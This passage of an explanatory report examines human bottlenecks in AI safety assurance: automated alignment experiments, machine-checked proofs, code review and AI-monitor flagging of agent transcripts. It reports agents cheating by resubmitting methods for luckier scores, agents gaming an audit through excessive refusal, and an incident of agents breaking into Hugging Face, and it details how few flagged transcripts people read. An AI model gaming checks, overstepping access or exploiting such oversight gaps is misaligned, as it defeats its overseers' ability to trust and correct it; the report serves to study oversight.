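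The estimate excludes checking what the agents did, which Anthropic largely left to AI. A monitoring model scanned the transcripts of all 1,601 proposed methods, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The count excludes any cheating the monitor missed, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

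### How long a measure lasts

The examples only need to be checked once, because a correct label stays correct when a new model arrives. But someone has to read the responses again for each model, because a new model may misunderstand a test that the last one understood. Under the same assumptions, this would take 50 to 75 hours per model. If a new model arrived every three weeks, as happened at Anthropic in September 2026, the reading would take about half of one person's time, which a large company could easily spare.

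Replacing benchmarks is likely to take much more work. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on it. A model that scores lower might lack the ability the test requires, and one that scores higher has too little room to improve. A benchmark therefore stops being useful as models get better, and the paper lists the need to choose benchmarks for each model as a limitation. Other research groups had built most of the August benchmarks over several years, and neither paper estimates how long a replacement would take. The replacements may also take longer to run. Each August method involved half an hour of training and a short test, but some serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

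An automated audit can reduce this burden. In a further experiment on two larger open models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues scored ten kinds of failure with a single Petri audit instead of 30 to 50 benchmarks. For the Petri audits in the main study, people wrote a short instruction and a scoring guide for each failure, and the auditing model generated the scenarios. New scenarios should stay useful for longer than fixed questions.

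But people also had to think of ways a model could get a good audit score without becoming safer. The researchers added checks for four of them: producing gibberish, recognising the test, trading one failure for another and refusing too many requests. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring attempt got 48.02 points but failed the refusal check, and the best attempt that passed every check got 21.61. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections. If nobody had thought of the refusal check, the agents would have delivered a less helpful model with more than twice the audit score.

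AI can build some of the tests too. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) studied the behaviours behind an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The researchers first reproduced the behaviours in hand-built test environments, which was slow. They then automated the process with a method, built on Petri, that needed only a general description of each behaviour. It provoked the same behaviours but used a lot of computing power, and a second method used less. This is good evidence that a person no longer has to build every test. But the descriptions came from an incident that had already happened, and alignment tests at the time did not cover most of these behaviours. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict new failures from those of earlier models, which would help with this problem, but so far it is only a proposal.

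### Institutions or intelligence

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, argues that structural barriers are the main obstacle to automated alignment research and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It rejects the "big" claim for automated alignment research, which holds that AI ability is what limits productivity, so safety work will speed up as AI becomes more dangerous. Some researchers and forecasters conclude from this claim that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

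To use a thousand automated researchers, a company needs trusted measures, people who can check them, computing power set aside for safety, a way to get a good method into production, and managers who will act on bad news. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* argues that stopping a project indefinitely has to be a real possibility at every stage, and that everyone with power in the organisation must treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs. A better model does not make people willing to stop. If the critical period lasts only 6 to 12 months, a company that starts it without these things has little time to put them in place. Anthropic has already reported that its staff's work with AI produces far more ideas and tools than the company has the capacity to pursue.

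Parts of both experiments fit this argument. The August agents would have had nothing to optimise without benchmarks that other researchers had spent years producing. The April production trial tried only one method and one simple way of reading the model's preferences, even though the agents had produced many methods and the researchers knew of better ways to read the preferences. The trial was probably short of people's time or engineering support rather than ideas.

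Other parts fit it badly. The paper by Wen and colleagues has five authors and the one by Chen and colleagues has three, so the institution can be quite small for failures that are already easy to measure. AI also did work that an institution would otherwise assign to people, such as surveying the literature and enforcing the rules. The results on production models improved sharply between April and August, and the agents were more capable by August. That improvement doesn't prove that ability was the bottleneck, since the problem, the measure and the safeguards had also changed. A fair test would change only the agents.

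The closest evidence is a small comparison in the August study. For deception, a method near the bottom of the benchmark ranking scored 8.1 on the Petri audit, where lower is safer. A method near the middle scored 5.4, and the top-ranked method scored 5.7, which was no better within the margin of error. If this pattern is general, cleverer agents would soon exhaust what they could learn from the benchmarks, and further progress would require better ones. But Chen and colleagues compared only four methods for each of two failures, and they note that the small models or short training runs could also explain why the audit scores stopped improving.

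Africa offers a third explanation, that the scarce resource is the ability to turn a vague worry into a precise question. The August study needed this skill before any agent started. Its deception benchmarks covered models that say something they know to be false when under pressure, but not models that lie because somebody told them to. Chen and colleagues treat these as separate mechanisms, since a fix for one may not fix the other. More staff or computing power would not settle where to draw such a line, so a well-run institution could still have too few people who can draw it. Mistakes in drawing it may also be hard to notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated researchers can make systematic errors that nobody detects when a task has no clear criteria for success.

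Together, the experiments support a narrower claim than the position paper's. A few people with capable agents can make fast progress where good measures exist, and neither institutions nor intelligence holds them back much. Without such measures, somebody must first define the failure, and more capable agents may or may not learn to do that. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives one reason for optimism, which is that evaluation problems also slow down AI capabilities research, so a great deal of effort should go into solving them. That effort will probably help most with failures that also make a product worse, because developers have much less commercial reason to build tests for failures so rare that no customer has encountered them.

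## Machine-checked proofs: people write the statement and weigh its meaning

People had to read examples and responses from the benchmarks in Anthropic's experiments before anyone could trust a score. A computer can check every line of a formal mathematical proof, so no person has to read the proof to check it. If checking were the only work people did in assurance, machine-checked proofs would bring the human share close to zero. But although AI systems produced hundreds of these proofs in autumn 2026, experts still took about two weeks to assess each of two important sets of results.

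### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. A Lean file contains definitions that fix the meaning of the terms, a statement of the claim, and a proof, which is a list of steps. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and earlier theorems, and it rejects the whole proof if any step fails. The kernel applies the same rules to proofs by people and by AI, so a mathematician who trusts it can accept a million-line proof without reading it.

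However, the kernel cannot detect when a statement differs from the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's last theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n when n is 3 or more. A careless author might state it for all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but no valid proof of it exists, so anyone who tries to prove it will run into the mistake.

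A mistake in the other direction is easier to miss. Suppose the author requires n to be at least 3 and also at most 2. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem has no cases to cover. The kernel correctly accepts a very short proof, but the theorem has nothing to do with Fermat's problem.

Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny files, five of which seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Automated checks catch the files that add an axiom, leave a placeholder in the proof or skip the kernel. Three others tamper with definitions or types and pass every automated check, including a second kernel written in another language. Only someone who reads the statement and its definitions will notice the tampering. Kernels can also have bugs, as Lean's did in 2026, but a second kernel reduces that risk without adding human work.

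An expert can usually read a statement quickly, according to Xena, but new definitions can make this much slower. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that the statement's meaning depends on. At an assumed 100 lines an hour, one expert would need 56 hours to read the definitions, about 98% less than the 2,500 hours needed for all the code. In November, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

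The best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If somebody had defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and no proof would pass. This reasoning does not rule out a statement that is too weak, because a weak statement is easier to prove than the intended one.

Weaker theorems were common in the collection of 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Of 290 theorems with code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main result, so a reader who took "checked in Lean" to mean that a computer had checked the main theorem would have been wrong in those cases. OpenAI had never claimed that the code stated the main result. One paper concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main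 theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. The checking was still valuable. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers from the collection, none of which had Lean code.

### Fifteen days for the Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI announced a machine-checked proof on October 26, 2026, together with results in mathematics and computer science. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscripts as a form of raw research data. The company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", organising groups to understand the manuscripts. A five-person committee chaired by the physicist David Gross received the Yang–Mills proof and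 withheld it from publication during the review.

The committee started with the statement. On November 3, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They were also comparing the formal and informal versions, and planned to release the Lean proof once they had finished. Lausson (2026) reports in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the release came on November 10, with part of the material still missing. If the committee finished checking before the release, as planned, the check took at most 15 days.

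In a statement dated November 25, Douglas and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's formal theorem had at first been "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to formulate stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction rests on. Lean's kernel could not have caught either problem, because a theorem that is too weak can still have a valid proof, and Lean does not check citations.

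Formalising a proof can be much quicker than this. OpenAI's models proved another of the October 26 results, the local smoothing conjecture in analysis, on October 18, and the proof was formalised in Lean the next day. If formalising the Yang–Mills proof also took one day, the committee's 15 days were 94% of the total, and infinitely fast machines would have saved only one day. If it took a week, the committee's share was 68%, and faster machines could have sped up the whole process by a factor of at most about 1.5.

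Some of the delay before publication was due to policy. Many people objected to the committee's decision to withhold the proof. Douglas and colleagues defended a short, fixed hold, so that a result can appear with an account of what it does and does not establish, but they accepted that a group should not set such a policy for itself. The committee will release material without delay until physicists have discussed the question openly. On November 25 it published everything else it had received from OpenAI, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it knew of.

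This removed the wait for publication, but people still had to do the assessments. A developer faces the same choice with a new model. Early release creates an assurance lag but lets many more people look for faults. Releasing early is easier to defend for a proof than for a model, because an unassessed theorem can do little harm while people study it.

### Fourteen days for the lattice results

Lattice cryptography relies on the difficulty of certain problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two American standards for encryption and digital signatures, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use it to resist attacks by future quantum computers. On November 16, 2026, Anthropic shared machine-checked results on lattices, including a new quantum attack, with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. Anthropic published the results on November 30.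 CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared the same day, so the assessment took at most 14 days.

The proof establishes how the attack's running time grows as the lattice problem gets larger. People who use the standards need to know whether the attack can break their systems, and the theorem alone does not tell them. Leaving out smaller factors, the running time is

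n^(poly(k) × log n)

Here n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components, and poly(k) is a polynomial in k. The attack improves greatly on earlier ones as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA fix n at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing k.

The factors in the exponent also make an enormous difference. With n at 256 and logarithms to base 2, n^(log n) is 2⁶⁴, few enough steps to be alarming. Multiplying the exponent by 16 gives 2¹⁰²⁴. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two standards. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation and are still far from practical. The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it needs, so AI also sped up part of the work of judging significance.

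The panel's conclusion was provisional. It expected somebody to improve the attack soon, but could not say whether this would reduce the resources needed to break real systems. It advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, because the older systems they would otherwise keep using take far fewer quantum resources to break. It also recommended choosing the highest security level each application can support and designing systems so that their owners can replace a scheme quickly.

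Other experts then turned the assessment into advice and policy. On December 1, Ryan (2026) published *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, which gave guidance to people who used the standards or planned to. On December 3, NIST (2026), the US agency responsible for the standards, announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards' security. It urged organisations to speed up their transition, starting with high-risk systems. If NIST first saw the results when Anthropic published them, its assessment took three days.

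| What people had to decide | Yang–Mills proof | Lattice results |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the formal statement was the right one | At most 15 days | Time not reported separately |
| Who deserved credit | At most 30 days | Time not reported |
| What the result meant for systems in use | No system depended on it | At most 14 days for CIRG, then 3 for NIST to respond |

These are limits on elapsed time, and the experts may have worked for only a small part of it. The results also attracted some of the best-qualified people in the world. A single panel that spent 15 days on each of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code would need almost 12 years. Most of those theorems need far less scrutiny, and different mathematicians can read them at the same time, but few fields have enough specialists to give every AI-generated result the attention that Yang–Mills received.

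### Proving that an AI system is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes similar guarantees for AI systems. A developer would need a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification that defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then produce a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it does not. The developer would no longer have to infer safety from a sample of tests.

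At the time, writing proofs was slow work for specialists, so the verifier looked like a major obstacle. AI has since made proofs much easier to obtain, but this doesn't ensure that the world model is accurate or that the specification covers the harm. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a description of the world, and that nobody has precise enough descriptions of things like human biology. Even in a very simple system, the specification can fail to cover the harm.

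Researchers have spent years proving that image classifiers are robust, because changes too small for a person to see can make a classifier mislabel a picture. The usual specification for an image x is:

for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε, the network gives x′ the same label as x

In an invented example, a one-layer network takes images of road signs, each with 1,000 pixels whose brightness ranges from 0 to 1. It multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. For one photograph of a stop sign, the total is 4. The absolute values of the weights add up to 100, so changing every pixel by up to 0.03 can lower the total by at most 0.03 × 100, or 3. The total stays at 1 or above, so the network provably meets the specification with ε at 0.03.

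Then somebody puts a sticker on the sign. It covers 20 pixels, each with a weight of 0.5, and changes each by 0.8 in the direction that lowers the total. The total falls by 20 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8, to −4, and the network no longer reports a stop sign. The proof is still correct, because it covers only small changes to any number of pixels, and the sticker makes a large change to a few. Real networks have many layers and need more elaborate calculations, but the specification has the same form and also leaves out large changes to a few pixels.

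An engineer could add stickers, mud, snow and low sun to the specification, and a verifier could test the network against each one, but somebody would still have to think of them. Even if the list of image changes were complete, a proof would guarantee only the label, while the harm comes from a car that fails to stop. A useless network that labels every picture a stop sign would also satisfy the specification, because its label never changes.

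The dangers that concern frontier developers are harder to formalise. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people make a known weapon, and nobody has expressed that as a mathematical property of the model's outputs. Formal specifications work better for the software around a model. A developer could prove, for example, that programs in a test environment can connect only to a short list of addresses. People would then have to check that no address on the list forwards messages to the rest of the internet.

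### Letting AI write the specification

In *VERINA* (2025), Zhe Ye and colleagues tested how well language models could write short programs in Lean, specifications for those programs, and proofs that the programs met them. The best model got about half of the specifications right and completed fewer than 5% of the proofs in one attempt. Models have since become far better at proofs, and they can probably write better specifications too.

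But progress on specifications is harder to confirm, because no kernel can check that a specification matches what people want. Ye and colleagues compared the models' specifications with human-written ones, largely by testing whether they accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. In *CLEVER* (2025), Amitayush Thakur and colleagues used a stricter test, requiring a model to prove that its specification was equivalent to a hidden one written by people. Both methods work well for measuring a model's ability, but a company with a new safety problem can't use the second because it has no correct specification to compare with.

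Examples can still help people check a specification. A person who cannot read Lean can decide in seconds that a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign, and software can check whether the specification counts it as one. An AI system can search for borderline cases and for absurd systems that satisfy the specification, such as a network that labels everything a stop sign. It can also derive consequences of the specification for experts to judge, much as the Yang–Mills committee tested whether OpenAI's theorem was strong enough. Several AI systems can also write specifications independently and prove them equivalent. This catches slips, but not a misunderstanding that all the systems share.

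These methods reduce the human work and shift it from writing formulas to judging cases, but they don't eliminate it, because a set of examples can be incomplete in the same way as a specification. If nobody thinks of stickers, neither the specification nor the examples will include them. An AI system may propose cases that people miss, but somebody still has to decide whether each one is a harm worth ruling out. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream and that the difficulty would move to defining the specification correctly. The Yang–Mills review fits that prediction, since the committee found its technical fault in the theorem's statement and not in the proof.

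Replacing tests with proofs saves time only if the formal specification doesn't take too long. In the 100-day pipeline, 50-fold faster testing reduced the total to 36.3 days, including 10 for the specification. Suppose the proofs take no time and halve the 15 days of judging, because nobody has to generalise from a sample. Judging and the safety case would then take 17.5 days together, so the company would save time only if it could write and validate the formal specification in less than 18.8 days. If the specification took a month, the first model would take longer to assess than it would with fast testing.

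A safety team could reuse the specification for later models because, unlike a benchmark, it stays informative as models improve. Each later model might then need only the 17.5 days, assuming that the threat and the definitions stay the same. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, found that the second assumption is hard to maintain in mathematics. Guu's project connected two large collections of Lean code to formalise a theorem about the largest sporadic group. Even after the kernel had checked the proofs, somebody had to judge whether the definitions expressed the intended mathematics and whether later updates would preserve their meaning. This review takes a lot of work, so people are tempted to treat a successful kernel check as sufficient and build on definitions that nobody has examined. Guu calls the result "semantic debt". A safety team that reused its specifications would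 have to reread the affected definitions after each update, even if every proof still passed.

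## Checking what AI agents produce: code and transcripts

OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents wrote 130 billion tokens (word fragments). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them full-time. Nobody had to read them all, because a computer could check the proof.

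A kernel can't certify most of what agents produce. AI companies have to check the code their agents write, which goes into the systems that train, test and run models. They also check transcripts, the records of what agents wrote and did, for signs of harmful or unwanted behaviour. Slow code review holds up the work because a change usually waits until somebody approves it, but agents carry on whether or not anybody has read their transcripts.

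### Code review at Anthropic

Engineers submit code as pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that someone normally reviews before they are merged into the shared codebase. When Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, it also named human review as a new bottleneck. If an engineer used to spend 10% of the week reviewing colleagues' code, reviewing eight times as much at the same speed would take 80% of the week.

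A Claude model now checks proposed code changes at Anthropic for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. Anthropic studied past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so the AI reviewer adds something to human review. The finding doesn't show that AI could replace human review, because the AI would also have to catch the bugs that people catch, and the study didn't include those because they never cause incidents. The figure also doesn't count false alarms, which take up engineers' time.

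In October the company described a wider shortage, concluding that human attention had become the bottleneck for agents' output (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input.

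By Amdahl's formula, faster agents could speed up such a session by a factor of at most 1.25, because even infinitely fast agents would remove only the other 20% of the time. If people responded twice as quickly and the agents got no faster, the speedup would be 1.67.

But an agent can be waiting because a person is reading its output, helping another agent or sleeping. Someone running five agents that each work a fifth of the time has, on average, one working at any moment, and may be fully occupied with the other four. That is fine if idle agents cost little. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The 80% figure is therefore good evidence about the latency of a single session, but weak evidence about how much the whole company can produce.

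Reading times give a better idea of the load on people. Hochstein reports the study's estimates of how long one person would need to read a week of output from their own agents, at 250 words a minute. The estimates are 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would cover about 9% of the output.

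Employees have responded by changing how they manage the queue. The share of their interactive sessions devoted to "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor agents, rose from 10% to 22%. Some have an agent sort the requests that other agents send them, or have one agent review another's work. Sorting helps because agents signal urgency badly. One engineer complained that they ask for help with trivial problems as urgently as with serious ones. Meeting time has also risen, by 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone, which leaves less time for reading.

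### A company that doubled its output

Anthropic's figures mix the effects of AI with everything else that changed at a fast-growing company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) could separate the two better. It followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months.

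The developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers measured how each person's output changed after starting and compared that with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. This removes the effect of anything that affected everybody at once, such as pressure to meet the target. It can't rule out that some developers changed other habits in the month they adopted AI.

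The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The main estimate is that AI increased output by 46%. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, but in a less strict comparison it had doubled after nine months. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company was unusually favourable for AI, with no limits on tool spending and a lot of new code. In its older code, the gain was small and could have been due to chance.

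The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The table combines the study's growth rates and percentages, counting the original output as 100 pull requests. The numbers are approximate.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
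| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

The number of reviews with a written comment grew by a factor of 1.7, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the average reviewer commented on only about 11% more pull requests than before. Most of the additional pull requests went through with a silent approval or no human review. He et al. also found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled.

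If the company had still required a written human comment on 39% of pull requests, and reviewers had worked at their old rate, output could have grown only by a factor of 1.5. It grew by a factor of 3.1 because the company let people examine a smaller share. An organisation can exceed the limit it would calculate from Amdahl's law in this way without anyone working much faster.

Delays grew as well, but much less. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received more comments but went through no more rounds of revision, so reviewers seem to have needed longer to deal with them. The real delay may be greater, because late in the study the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which shortened the wait for many of them.

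The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones (reverts) fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that the human reviews the company dropped had done little to improve quality. But people revert a change only after somebody notices a fault, and they were now looking less closely. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, since reverts miss many defects as well as code that will be hard to maintain. Code review also spreads knowledge of the code among engineers, which a count of reverts cannot measure.

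### Evidence from other companies

Some companies have seen much longer delays. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data that the firm Faros AI collected in 2025 from over 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks. Their review time rose by 91%, their average pull request was 154% larger and their bug counts rose by 9%. The increase in merged pull requests was close to the one He and colleagues observed. The two studies' delay figures are not strictly comparable, since one compares teams and the other compares pull requests by the same author. Still, the longer delays are what one would expect if the Faros teams had kept more of their human review.

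AI-assisted code in public repositories also tends to get less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate held steady. For pull requests with detectable AI use, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The number of review comments per thousand lines fell much more. By June 2026, it was 36% as high on AI-assisted pull requests as it had been on all pull requests in early 2024.

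On pull requests without detectable AI use, the figure was 46%. Comments on this code fell almost as much as on AI-written code, so the fall can't be due only to AI-written code needing less discussion. Reviewers may be spreading a fixed amount of attention over everything they receive. Some of the apparently human code probably also came from AI, since the researchers could detect only traceable use.

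Merged code is also some distance from a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If coding became 2.8 times faster and nothing else changed, Amdahl's formula shows how much of the work of a release was coding:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/2.8) = 1.3, so p ≈ 0.36

Infinitely fast coding would then speed up releases by a factor of at most 1.56. This estimate is rough, because 180% is the top of a range and developers may have put more into each release. But the result fits Amdahl's law better than the doubling of pull requests does. The number of pull requests mostly reflects the step that AI accelerated, while releases also depend on the work that remained slow.

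### From 100,000 flags to 50 transcripts

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. People cannot read everything these agents do, so AI monitors read the transcripts first and flag any that look harmful or unwanted. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three measures for the public to track: how much AI research AI performs, how agents are overseen, and how the company allocates its computing power. Pistillo and colleagues combined figures from that publication and Anthropic's August risk report.

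| Transcripts on Anthropic's most-used internal platform | Per week | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 50 to 100 million | 100% |
| Flagged by AI monitors | About 100,000 | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| Read by people | About 50 | 0.00005% to 0.0001% |

Pistillo and colleagues inferred the total from the flag rate of one or two per thousand. AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people read the 0.05% that remain. People almost always read them within a week of the agent's work, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. If 50 transcripts arrive each week and each waits less than a week, fewer than 50 are waiting at any time, so a company that published only its delays would appear to have no bottleneck.

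At an assumed half an hour each, reading 50 transcripts takes 25 hours, less than one person's working week. Reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts would take 50,000 hours, or 1,250 people working full time for a week. Anthropic, with just over 3,500 employees, could not come close to reading them all, but it could easily read many more than 50. How many transcripts people read probably depends more on how many the filters pass on than on how many people are available.

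Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which people would take 100 weeks to clear at 50 a week. But Anthropic's monitors already produce 5,000 flags about every eight hours, and at the usual filtering rate only two or three of those would reach a person. The backlog would form only if people had to read all 5,000, and even then 63 people could clear it in a week at half an hour per transcript. Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could speed up in an emergency, but consider it unclear whether they could keep up with a severe incident, in which agents may keep acting and triggering new flags.

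OpenAI's reports imply that 10 to 100 of every million trajectories (records of work) from its internal coding agents went on to further review, compared with one or fewer per million at Anthropic. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's figure dates from March and counts cases that its monitoring system escalated, while Anthropic's counts transcripts that people read.

OpenAI says its monitor reviews a complete conversation within about 30 minutes of its end. Staff who receive an urgent alert should either quickly recognise it as a false alarm or pause the agent within 30 minutes. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run stopped 2.5 hours after that. The whole response took up to 168 minutes, nearly all of it after the person had started work. An instant monitor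 would have shortened the response by at most 9%, a speedup of 1.1, and a larger team could have saved no more than three minutes by opening the case sooner.

### What 50 transcripts can show

Suppose people read 50 of the week's 100,000 flagged transcripts, chosen at random, and found nothing wrong. If 6% of the flagged transcripts had a real problem, there would be only about a 4.5% chance that a sample of 50 included none of them. So the readers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 6%, provided they would recognise any problem they saw. A rate just under 6% would still mean almost 6,000 transcripts with real problems that week.

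Larger samples lower the bound slowly. A full year of samples with no problems found, 2,600 transcripts in all, would lower it to about 0.12%, or 115 problems a week. This assumes the agents and monitors stay the same all year, which is unlikely when new models arrive so often.

AI systems choose the 50 transcripts that people read, and good filters make those 50 much more likely to include a disaster than a random 50 would be. But because the selection isn't random, people can't use it to estimate how many problems remain among the other 99,950 flagged transcripts, or among the millions that the monitors never flagged. If people chose 10 of the 50 at random, finding no problems in those 10 would show only that the rate of problems was below about 26%.

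A company of Anthropic's size could afford to have people read a separate random sample. Reading 300 transcripts a week at half an hour each would take 150 hours, or about four people, and finding no problems in a week's sample would put that week's rate below 1%. A shortage of readers is therefore a poor reason for not having such an estimate. A lack of expertise may be a better reason, if few people can understand what the agents were doing.

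The reliability of both methods depends on how many problems the readers miss, and neither company has published that figure. Anthropic did not extensively evaluate its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting known faults in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. American airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo Research has already run such tests on AI monitors at both companies. The results may be too favourable, since reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

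### Coverage instead of delay

Review coverage depends on how much time people have and how much they would need:

coverage = hours available for review / (number of items × hours per item)

If the number of items triples and the hours available stay the same, reviewers must let the queue grow, spend less time on each item or read a smaller share. He and colleagues observed some extra delay and a large drop in the share reviewed. For transcripts at Anthropic, people adjust almost entirely by reading a smaller share, because they read so few and read those promptly.

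Lower coverage also reduces the human share in Amdahl's formula. In a hypothetical example, an agent works for 30 minutes and a person takes another 30 to read the transcript. If people read every transcript, reading takes half the total time, so faster agents can at most double the rate at which work gets done and checked. If people read one transcript in 100, the average reading time falls to 0.3 minutes per task and the maximum speedup rises from 2 to 101, even though people read no faster.

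Companies gain more from each cut in the human share of the work as automation advances. Halving a human share of 20% raises the maximum speedup from 5 to 10, and halving it again raises it to 20. Pistillo and colleagues use Amdahl's law to argue that competition will therefore push companies to hand over the remaining human steps. The figures on code review are consistent with that prediction, although He's company had also set an explicit target for output and none for review.

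Software developers disagree about whether the loss of coverage matters. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the obstacle to AI's promised productivity gains and another that wants people to remain accountable at every step. The company StrongDM takes the first view to its limit by instructing its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Many developers take a position in between, such as keeping human review for particular concerns. AI can help these reviewers by explaining changes and pointing out which ones deserve attention.

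Unread work is a problem for safety assurance even if most of it is harmless, because a risk report has to give reasons for believing that it is harmless. Pistillo and colleagues propose that governments treat a lengthening review time as an alarm, but a company that keeps its review time constant by reading a smaller share of the work would not trigger it. Their proposal partly covers this case because it also asks companies to report separately on flags that AI resolves without human review.

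He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review. Such targets would make the human bottleneck visible again, and meeting them could require many more reviewers. To keep written human comments on 39% of its pull requests, the company they studied would have needed about 3.1 times as many reviewers as in early 2025, roughly double the number it actually had.

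## Judging what safety results mean

Someone still has to decide what the results imply about real danger, no matter how much code or how many transcripts people read. This step, judging significance, takes 15 days in the 100-day example, and no other step takes longer once AI has sped up the testing. AI could shorten it if its judgement were good enough, but three attempts to measure that judgement in 2026 gave results ranging from near chance to better than experts.

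### Tasks without a clear right answer

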